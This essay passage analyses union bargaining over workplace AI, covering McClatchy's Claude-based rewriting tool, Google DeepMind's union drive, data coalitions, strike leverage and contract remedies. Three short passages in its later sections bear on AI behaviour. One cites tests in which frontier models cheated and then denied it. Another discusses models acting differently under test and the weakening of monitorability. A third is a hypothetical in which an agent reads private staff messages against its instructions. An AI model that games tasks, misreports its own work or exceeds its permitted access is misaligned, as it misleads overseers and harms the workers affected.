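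Job applicants cannot vote in works council elections. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, about 11% of companies used AI for the first screening of applications. The council can ask about such a tool, but some of the employees who elect it may welcome one that favours their friends.

The usual reply is that protecting workers' interests often protects other people too. Journalists do not want false stories next to their names, so the clause that the Politico guild enforced against faulty AI reports also served readers. Nurses who win time to finish a call may spare patients a second one, and Kaiser Permanente's agreement with its unions includes commitments on care. Call-centre staff also have reason to object to bad chatbots. O'Brady says chatbots take the simple questions and leave staff with complicated calls from people who are already angry. A chatbot that solved more problems,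 or let callers reach a person sooner, would help both staff and callers.

This works when the same fault hurts both groups and members can see it, but not when fixing the fault would leave members worse off. For example, a limit on searching AI transcripts protects staff from unfair dismissal but could also hide the call in which an agent misled a customer about a fee. The parties could let the company search a transcript to settle the customer's complaint but restrict the transcript's use in discipline. A union has little reason to suggest allowing the search unless someone speaks for the customer.

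A union can also be sincere but wrong in claiming that a rule protects the public. A hospital union may believe that having a nurse check every AI recommendation makes patients safer. The effect on safety depends on how many errors the nurses catch and how much longer patients wait, and the hospital can measure both. If it published the figures, patients' groups could judge the rule.

Contractors may be worse off than customers, because an agreement can push risks onto them. If a union wins strict limits on monitoring, the company can send calls to an outside supplier that has no such limits. Doellgast told Portside that American workers without a union have no right to information about AI, and "all they see is the effects of the technologies on them". A union can reduce the risk to contractors by insisting that suppliers follow the same monitoring rules. That would also protect its own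 members' jobs, since the company would have less to gain by outsourcing.

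## Bargaining with the companies that build the models

An employer that rents a general-purpose AI model controls only part of what the system does. The employer writes the model's instructions, decides what staff may use it for and arranges for its output to be checked. The developer that trained the model largely determines how often it makes mistakes, what it refuses to do and when a new version replaces the old one. A union that bargains only with the employer can influence the developer's part only indirectly, if at all.

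### McClatchy's rewriting tool

In early 2026 the American newspaper chain McClatchy introduced a "content scaling agent" that runs on Claude, Anthropic's model. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, an editor enters the web addresses of one or more published articles and picks up to five target audiences and a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The software rewrites the reporting, or turns it into bullet points or a video script. It turned a Miami Herald story of nearly 1,100 words about supermarket weighing scales into a 212-word summary.

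| Decision | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|
| Audience, length and style | McClatchy |
| Byline and AI label | McClatchy |
| Who checks the text before publication | McClatchy |
| How often the model confuses two sources | Anthropic |
| What the model refuses to write | Anthropic, though McClatchy can add restrictions |
| When a model version is withdrawn | Anthropic |

Anthropic shapes Claude partly through *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document used in training. Under it, Claude should give weight to instructions from "operators", the businesses that build products on it, and from the people who use those products. Operators must also follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. A reporter whose article an editor feeds into the tool is at most a third party, whose interests Claude should consider but whose instructions it need not follow. Anthropic is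 not her employer, so it has no duty to bargain with her union.

McClatchy had assured the Sacramento Bee's union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April the tool produced an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress in which one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the rewrite and missed the mistake. Setty (2026), in *Erroneous AI*, suggests they may have missed it because the tool had given them a new layer of checking to do. McClatchy said an editor had found it unclear which witness a statement came from. The company changed the text but published no correction.

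Suppose a newsroom publishes 20 rewrites a day, the model puts an error into 2% of them, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors. One error then reaches readers about every ten days (20 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.1 a day). The union can bargain with McClatchy over the number of rewrites and the time allowed for review. The model's error rate depends somewhat on McClatchy's instructions but mostly on the model itself, and a new version could change it overnight.

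A contract could require the company to test each new version on a fixed set of old articles before switching, and to stop using it if it made too many errors. The set would have to be large, because even if 200 rewrites contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3/200, at 95% confidence). McClatchy probably could not make Anthropic retrain a model, but it could change supplier, and its union could bargain over when it must do so.

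### Bylines, a contract and layoffs

The journalists had more success with the decisions that McClatchy controlled. Some of their contracts let reporters withhold their bylines, and more than 30 staff at the Sacramento Bee did so in a letter of 27 March, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Management put an editor's name on the rewrites instead. Kathy Vetter, a senior news executive, had told staff that the company would use reporters' names wherever their contracts allowed it. Where reporters could refuse, she said, it would still use their work without crediting them. The company could do this because it owns their reporting.

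McClatchy gave the non-union journalists at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania a reason to organize when it put their names on AI-written stories. All seven signed union cards within two weeks, according to NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. By August they had an agreement that let them withhold their bylines without penalty.

Several other McClatchy unions filed grievances because their contracts required notice of new technology, normally 30 days. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Sacramento newsroom learned of the tool only when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary. No result of these grievances appears to be public.

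Journalists at five McClatchy papers in Washington State and Idaho struck for one day in May and ratified a three-year contract in June. It covers 52 union members, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). McClatchy may not use AI to replace staff or cut their hours, and it must disclose AI use to readers. Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) adds that a person must review anything AI generates before publication, and that managers may not discipline journalists for a chatbot's mistakes. The reported terms limit how McClatchy uses the model but set no standard for the model itself. During the talks, the company also refused to promise corrections for AI errors or to rule out publishing deepfakes, according to Columbia Journalism Review. McClatchy could have agreed to both on its own, so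 the developer's role explains only some of what the union failed to get.

In September McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications, including ten of the 22 guild members at the Idaho Statesman. Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* quotes Bryan Clark, one of the ten, who expected the union to go to arbitration if AI took over the laid-off workers' jobs. The Sacramento contract is weaker because it forbids only layoffs that AI "directly" causes.

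An unnamed person close to the decision told The New York Times that McClatchy's layoffs were not about AI. Two months later, executives told staff about plans to put AI agents into the daily workflow and automate "non-core as well as core functions". The recording used in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) could help a union argue that AI is replacing its members, but the union would still have to show which work the agents had taken over. McClatchy is also launching four lifestyle websites with AI-generated articles, and a newsroom contract may not apply to sites that union members never worked on.

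### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Employees of the company that trains the model could form a union and bargain with it. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to form one, mainly because of military contracts. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

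The organisers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the old pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. That right would not by itself stop a project, since Google could give the work to someone else.

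In April, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted on the campaign to unionize, and 98% of those voting backed it. Nolan (2026) notes in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that employees outside the union could not vote. Without a membership figure, the result shows little about how many of the roughly 1,000 staff concerned want a union.

The CWU and a second union, Unite, wrote to management in early May to ask for recognition. Google declined on 20 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The CWU later complained that management had treated the meetings as a box-ticking exercise. Google replied that it had acted in good faith throughout.

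On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for compulsory recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, reports that they asked the committee to confirm they had enough support for a ballot. By early December the committee had not announced a decision, and Google still did not recognise the unions. The organisers expect the ballot soon.

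Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says the unions would represent 1,200 staff and that a simple majority of votes would be enough. If half the staff voted, 301 votes would win. Under the old rule that 40% of the whole unit had to vote in favour, the unions would have needed 480 votes.

### Whether military use is a subject for bargaining

Winning the ballot would not oblige Google to discuss its military contracts, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays. Google used those terms in May when it declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", and Steinhorn reports that management now argues that the law does not require it to bargain over the organisers' wider demands. On the usual reading of the law, management is right. The unions could perhaps use pay bargaining to secure the right to refuse projects, by asking that nobody lose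 salary or a bonus for doing so. Google would have to agree voluntarily to an ethics body or a ban on military customers.

The unions could strike to get that agreement, but British law protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, the allocation of work or discipline. A right to refuse military projects would be a term of employment, so a strike for it has a reasonable claim to protection. A strike to make Google cancel a contract with a foreign government would be much riskier, because a court might see the dispute as political.

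The staff have more leverage than their legal rights give them. These researchers are hard to replace, and DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, whose account is based on interviews with two organisers and a former researcher. Staff have discussed "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to improve Gemini significantly. But current and former employees told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had reduced staff's leverage. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, and a London union could not stop colleagues elsewhere from doing the work.

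In 2018 Google's staff forced the company to give up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone operations, after thousands of them signed a petition. The programme continued without Google, and Computer Weekly mentions reports that it was used for targeting in the Iran war. A refusal at DeepMind could have the same result, because the Pentagon has agreements with six other AI companies. DeepMind's staff could keep their own work out of a weapons system, but they would need allies at the other companies to keep those companies' AI out as well.

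The campaign would not close the gap at McClatchy either. DeepMind's researchers might win a say over what Google builds, but their union would be accountable to its own members, and a reporter whose newspaper paid to use Gemini would have no vote in it.

### Joint bargaining by people who produce data

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and others pool the rights to their work in organisations that negotiate with AI developers for them. These "data intermediaries" could ask for payment, regular reports or limits on what a model built with the data may do. For example, a photographers' association might license its archive on condition that the developer not sell imitations of living members' styles.

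Their argument starts from an old problem in economics, which is that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero even when it was expensive to produce. A large AI company can then collect most of the value because it has the computing power and capital to use the information. An intermediary would restore some of the price by withholding the data until both sides agreed on terms.

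Members would have to know what their data is worth. Otherwise, the photographers could not tell whether €1 million was a good offer. Vincent and colleagues therefore want better methods for measuring how much particular data improves a model. They also want systems that let a buyer inspect data without copying it and that track where the data goes.

Competition law is a serious obstacle, and Vincent and colleagues suggest it may be the most basic one. Freelancers who set a joint price for their archives can look like a cartel, just as self-employed drivers can. The 2022 ruling for the Puerto Rican jockeys might not help them, because it depended on the dispute being about payment for labour, and a licence for old photographs looks more like the sale of a product. Songwriters in the United States license their work jointly through ASCAP and BMI, but under court decrees that let a judge set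 the fee if talks fail.

Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities to publish guidance or rules on which joint ventures are lawful. Guidance would reassure people, but a statute would be safer, because in America guidance would not stop a private company from suing the venture for triple damages. Coffey (2024), who leads an American news publishers' association, urged Congress to pass a bill that would have let publishers negotiate jointly with companies such as Google and Meta. The bill did not become law. It would also have left reporters represented by publishers such as McClatchy, whose interests in the talks would differ from theirs. The writers' and actors' contracts of 2026 have a similar gap, since studios only have to report and discuss some training licences.

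Even a lawful coalition has little leverage if a developer can get similar data elsewhere. The most a developer should pay is:

maximum price = cost of the next-best source + extra value of the coalition's data

If another archive would cost the developer €2 million and the photographers' better pictures are worth an extra €500,000 to it, the photographers can get at most €2.5 million. If the developer can lawfully train on free copies from the web, the maximum falls to €500,000.

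Vincent and colleagues want producers to publish and license their work in ways that keep AI companies from training on it without a deal. Paywalls and technical blocks can help protect new work but do little about copies a developer already has. They also don't stop a developer from training on the output of a rival's model that was trained on the same pictures. The coalition may be unstable too, because if 95 of 100 similar archives hold out, the other five can sell at a good price, and every member knows this. A striking union has the same problem with strikebreakers, but it can detect them more easily because it can see who enters the workplace.

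The proposal seems most promising for information that few others can supply and that quickly goes out of date. An AI company can find millions of other sunset photographs, but not another account of last night's council meeting in Tacoma if only one reporter attended. That reporter may still lack leverage, because AI companies may not value the account enough to pay for it. Vincent and colleagues call joint bargaining the shortest and "perhaps only" path to a less concentrated AI economy, which goes well beyond their evidence. Their position paper does not test whether a coalition would hold together.

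### Public consultation on a model's rules

Developers have also asked the public what rules a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, recruited about 1,000 American adults for an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. Anthropic removed duplicate and irrelevant proposals, turned the most widely supported of the rest into principles and trained a small model on them.

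The public's principles overlapped by about half with the ones Anthropic was then using, and emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on the public's principles did about as well on tests of mathematics and language as a similar model trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. The experiment showed that a developer can turn public votes into training rules without making the model noticeably worse.

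Anthropic did not let the vote determine its products, but in 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people about its rules for models, and it adopted some of the resulting proposals and declined others.

In the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and colleagues thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers for their contributions and list several Claude models among the authors. Anthropic does not appear to have held another public vote. The text is 79 pages long, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal commentary, and Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have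 written a more suitable version for them.

Consultation can include people no union represents, and a good sample of the public may be more representative than the most active members of a union. But the participants in 2023 had no power to refuse. If they had all rejected a principle, Anthropic could still have used it, and if they had all walked out, it could have recruited another thousand people. The Sacramento reporters had a say over less, but when they withheld their bylines, McClatchy had to publish the rewrites without their names.

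A developer could give a public panel a similar power by promising in a contract not to change certain rules without the panel's consent. The panel would need its own lawyers, the right to see test results, and members whom the developer could not replace after an unwelcome vote.

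## Whether bargaining would work with more capable AI

Unions' gains over AI so far have depended on four conditions. Employers needed their workers enough to fear a strike. Representatives could find out, at least roughly, what a system did. Agreements and rulings usually arrived while the disputed system was still in use. Employers controlled their systems well enough to keep their promises. More capable AI could weaken all four, though probably not at the same rate or in every workplace.

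### When a strike stops being expensive

Suppose a 30-day strike would cost an employer $2 million a day, or $60 million, and a clause that the union wants would cost it $20 million over the life of the contract. The employer should accept the clause. Now suppose AI can keep up a share s of normal output while the staff are out:

cost of the strike = (1 − s) × $60 million

If AI maintains half the output during a strike, the strike costs the employer $30 million, and the employer should still accept the clause. At two-thirds, the strike costs $20 million, the same as the clause. Above that, the strike costs less than the clause ($12 million at 80%, for example), so the threat no longer gives the employer enough reason to accept.

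The union could strike for longer, but its members would lose more money. At 80%, the employer loses $400,000 a day, so the strike would have to last 50 days to cost it $20 million. If 3,000 strikers each give up $250 a day, their combined loss rises from $22.5 million after 30 days to $37.5 million after 50.

Among other simplifications, the model treats the cost of the clause as fixed, but a clause that keeps people in jobs AI could do becomes more expensive as AI improves. If the clause costs $40 million, the threat fails once AI can keep up a third of output. AI can also make a stoppage more expensive. If staff who work with AI produce twice as much, so that a full stoppage costs $4 million a day, the threatened loss exceeds the cost of the original $20 million clause until AI can keep up five-sixths of output.

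The share of output that AI can maintain during a strike may be much smaller than the share of tasks it can do. An airline that automated everything except flying the planes would still have no flights if its pilots went on strike. The people who do the remaining essential tasks could have more leverage than before, even if there are far fewer of them. Neither side knows in advance how much output AI can maintain. An employer that overestimates it may refuse a clause, then discover in the second week of a strike that nobody is correcting the software's mistakes.

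### The disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's labour. Companies pay wages because they need staff, and staff spend the wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even autocrats a reason to educate their citizens and avoid antagonising them too much. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, boycotting companies or going on strike.

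If AI can do nearly all the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage because employers will be able to use AI instead of union members. Competition makes this hard to resist, since a company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not. This can happen without anyone intending it or any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues also compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to a state funded by oil revenue, which can ignore its citizens.

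The argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. As long as some essential work still needs people, those who do it can strike. But their leverage might decline with little warning. In a simplified projection in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it has taken over the last ones. If leverage followed the same path, unions could still be bargaining successfully shortly before they lost it.

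*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. But strikes, new laws and public anger could each interrupt that progress.

One reply to the disempowerment argument is that some rights do not depend on strikes. A German works council is not allowed to strike, but an employer whose AI could maintain 90% of its output would still need the council's consent to use software that can monitor staff. The employer would not need that consent to replace staff, however, and since a council requires at least five permanent employees, a company that automated all but four jobs at a site would no longer have a council there.

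Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that relying on the law shifts the burden onto the state, which may itself come to need people less. This seems too pessimistic about the law. Pensioners do little paid work and cannot usefully strike, yet they vote, and many governments spend heavily on them. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and has kept both its elections and its strong unions. Neither example is conclusive, since pensioners have working relatives who expect to retire one day, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. But both suggest that rights can outlast the economic need that helped create them, especially if people win the rights early.

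Another reply is to ban AI replacements during strikes, as the actors' 2026 contract partly does for digital replicas. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 documents on union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University and counted 19 instances of technology-aided "scabbing", or strikebreaking. The first author helped to organise the Boston campaign and the team did not search for the employers' side, so the count shows that the tactic exists but not how common it is.

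A ban on replacing strikers with AI would be awkward to write. American law lets employers hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay, so Congress would be forbidding employers to use software where they may lawfully hire people. And if AI already does 80% of the work on an ordinary day, the employer leaves the software running when the strike begins and brings in no replacement that the law could ban. A ban on any increase in AI use during a strike would still leave s at 80%, and the union needs it below two-thirds.

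Customers and voters could also put pressure on employers. Customers may refuse to deal with a company that has dismissed its staff, but many will prefer lower prices, and most depend on wages themselves. People who lose their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that companies made rich by AI will use the money to influence policy and public opinion. They may well be right, so unions have reason to seek legislation while employers still need their members' labor.

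### Hyundai's humanoid robots

A dispute at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, is a current test. Hyundai plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and later at other plants. In January 2026 its Korean union warned that "not a single robot" could enter its members' workplaces without an agreement. The company replied that the robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

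In June more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to authorise a strike. The union demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" (Lee, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026). Stan described the demand as a veto over the robots (*Hyundai robot strike*, 2026), whereas Pearl thought the union accepted that the robots were coming and wanted a deal to soften the impact (*A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, 2026).

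Hyundai's union stopped work 15 times in July and August, for 60 hours in total, including its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) gives an industry estimate of 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gives Hyundai's own estimate of over 1 trillion won. Both figures are for sales, not profit, and Hyundai can build some of the cars later, so the strikes probably cost it much less than either figure, and the value of the union's leverage is hard to estimate even after a strike.

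The settlement raised base pay by 4.1% and added large bonuses. On AI, the two sides agreed to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). The company will also share information about new projects and hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028, just over 1% of the union's membership. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) report a view that the deal is a compromise between the speed of automation and job security. That description seems generous, because the published terms contain no veto and no guarantee against job losses. Members approved the deal with 61.55% of the votes cast.

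Hyundai's sister company Kia reached a tentative deal on the same day without a strike. *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026) reports that the deal includes a promise to respond jointly to industrial change and to try to turn competitiveness into secure jobs. Hyundai's strikers therefore do not seem to have won much more on AI than Kia's workers, who did not strike, although Hyundai's strikes may have influenced Kia's managers.

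The union probably got this result because it used its leverage on other issues, not because it lacked leverage. Atlas was not yet working on the Korean assembly lines, so it could not have kept up output there during a strike. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) lists pay, bonuses, retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the disputed issues and does not mention robots. Members may reasonably prefer money now to protection from a machine that is years away. But a union is strongest before the machine arrives, when its members have the least reason to prioritize that protection.

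The union has at least one more chance to bargain before 2028, because the two sides postponed part of the bonus dispute to next year's negotiations. The American plant in Georgia is a bigger problem, because an agreement with the Korean union does not cover it. The Free Press Journal's *Hyundai Motor Labour Union Vows To Block Humanoid Robots Without Prior Approval* reports that the union already objects to moving production there. If the Georgia plant can build the cars that striking Korean workers do not, it weakens a strike just as AI that keeps up output does.

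### What to check when there are no weights

Foodinho's riders could in principle bargain over the percentages in a formula, but newer systems may have no such formula. Suppose a supermarket uses an agent to manage its rotas. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself with tools such as email and databases. This one reads staff messages, checks sales forecasts, offers shifts and approves leave. Not even the developer can say how much weight it gives to a person's sick leave.

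Negotiators can still bargain over how the model is deployed: its written instructions, the data and tools it can access, the decisions that need a person's approval, and the records it keeps. Access is the easiest of these to check. A union's technician could verify in a few minutes whether the agent's account can open medical files.

To learn how the agent treats people, representatives have to test it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. The union could write 400 requests for a Saturday off and submit each one twice, changing only whether the employee had been ill the month before. Suppose the agent gives both versions the same answer in 370 pairs. In 22 of the other 30, it refuses only the employee who had been ill, and in 8 it refuses only the healthy one. If illness made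 no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The union would then have good evidence of a problem without knowing anything about the model's internals.

The test should use copies of real requests, because a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Representatives would also need logs of the agent's actual decisions to see whether the same pattern appears there.

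The agent's own account of its reasons is much weaker evidence. When the institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An employee with a right to an explanation could therefore get a fluent but false one if her employer just asks the agent why it refused her leave.

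*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected. In a bargained agreement, limits on access should hold up better as this happens than clauses that depend on someone reading a model's reasoning.

### Contracts that outlast the software

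Leading developers now release new models every few months. If an employer's supplier replaces its model every four months, the employer would go through this many versions during some of the processes described earlier:

| Process | Length | New versions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Nanterre lawsuit to ruling, 2026 | 10 weeks | Fewer than 1 |
| Hyundai's 2026 talks, first meeting to tentative deal | 111 days | About 1 |
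| Politico dispute, first use to settlement | 21 months | 5 |
| Writers' and actors' 2026 contracts | 4 years | 12 |
| Dockworkers' 2025 contract | 6 years | 18 |

More capable AI hardly affects some clauses, such as UPS's ban on cameras that record drivers and the Hollywood writers' pay rule. It affects the actors' test of "significant additional value" more, because in 2029 an arbitrator will have to apply that test to technology that nobody in the 2026 talks had seen.

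Slow enforcement is the more serious problem. By the time an arbitrator rules on a tool, the employer may have replaced it several times and can argue that the ruling concerns a product it no longer uses. A contract can prevent this argument by also covering the tool's successors. When employers replace tools faster, they are also more tempted to ignore a clause and accept losing the arbitration later.

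Robots give negotiators more time than software does. Hyundai announced its plans for Atlas about two years before the first deployment, long enough for two rounds of annual talks. A bank can give thousands of employees a new AI model overnight.

### When the system disobeys the employer

A collective agreement binds the employer, which is enough if the employer controls what the system does. But Taylor and colleagues write that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

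Suppose the supermarket has agreed not to use private messages to judge staff and puts this rule in the agent's instructions. A manager asks the agent why the Saturday shift was short-staffed. The agent can access the company's chat system, so it reads the messages anyway and reports that two employees had planned to call in sick. The manager gives both a written warning.

The supermarket has kept the agreement if it promised only not to *instruct* software to read private messages. But if it promised that nobody would be disciplined because of a private message, however the company obtained it, an arbitrator could cancel both warnings. Unions should therefore word such clauses in terms of the result. Employers will object that they cannot control everything a model does. That is a fair argument against heavy penalties for a fault nobody could have foreseen, but the employer chose the system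 and had more control over it than the employees did.

Cancelling the warnings does not correct the agent, and the developer is not a party to the agreement. The supermarket can remove the agent's access to the chat system, have another program check its actions, or switch it off. An agreement could require one of these steps within a day of a confirmed breach. Making the supermarket pay for the agent's mistakes would also give it a strong reason to press its supplier for a fix.

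### Remedies

Reopener clauses help contracts keep up with the speed of change in AI but give the union no new leverage. If the employer needs its staff less in 2029 than in 2026, reopening the contract could make the union worse off. A union would also want the old arrangements to stay in place during the talks, but this may be impossible with a rented model, because the developer can withdraw the old version. The contract should therefore name a fallback that does not depend on the supplier, such as a manager drawing up the rota.

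A standing joint committee can meet within days of an update, without waiting for a contract to expire. But Kaiser Permanente's task force can only advise, and Hyundai's promise to share information does not let the union refuse anything. A committee would be more useful if it could suspend a new system for, say, two weeks while someone tests it. The delay would be short for the employer, and the union would gain much of what a French staff committee gets from a quick court order.

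Independent technical auditors are the best solution to the observability problem. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor could do all three jointly for a union and an employer. She would run the paired test on leave requests before deployment, sample the logs during use, and find out how the agent got into the chat system after the incident with the private messages.

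An annual audit, which New York City requires for hiring software, would miss two of every three versions in the example above, so the contract should tie audits to updates. The two sides should also choose the auditor together, because an auditor whom only the employer can hire and dismiss has a reason to find little wrong. Even a good auditor may miss faults. The institute's primer describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, so nobody should treat a clean audit as proof that a system is safe.

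Sectoral agreements address the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but only within one country and industry. An online grocer with almost no staff might not belong to the employers' association, and Hyundai can expand in Georgia, where a Korean agreement would not apply. Sectoral agreements also tend to take longer to change, which is another reason to keep technical thresholds out of them.

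Unions can also use AI. Current models can cheaply do much of the technical work that few local unions have the staff to do. A union could have an agent write the 400 leave requests, read thousands of log entries and compare a supplier's new terms with the old ones before the next meeting. This would help the union observe what the system does and respond to changes faster.

The union would have to check the results, because an agent told to find discrimination may report it even where there is none, and a false accusation would damage the union's credibility. Members' files may also contain medical details that the union should not send to an outside company. Employers have the same tools, usually with better data and more money. AI could therefore make union negotiators far better informed while making the threat of a strike weaker.
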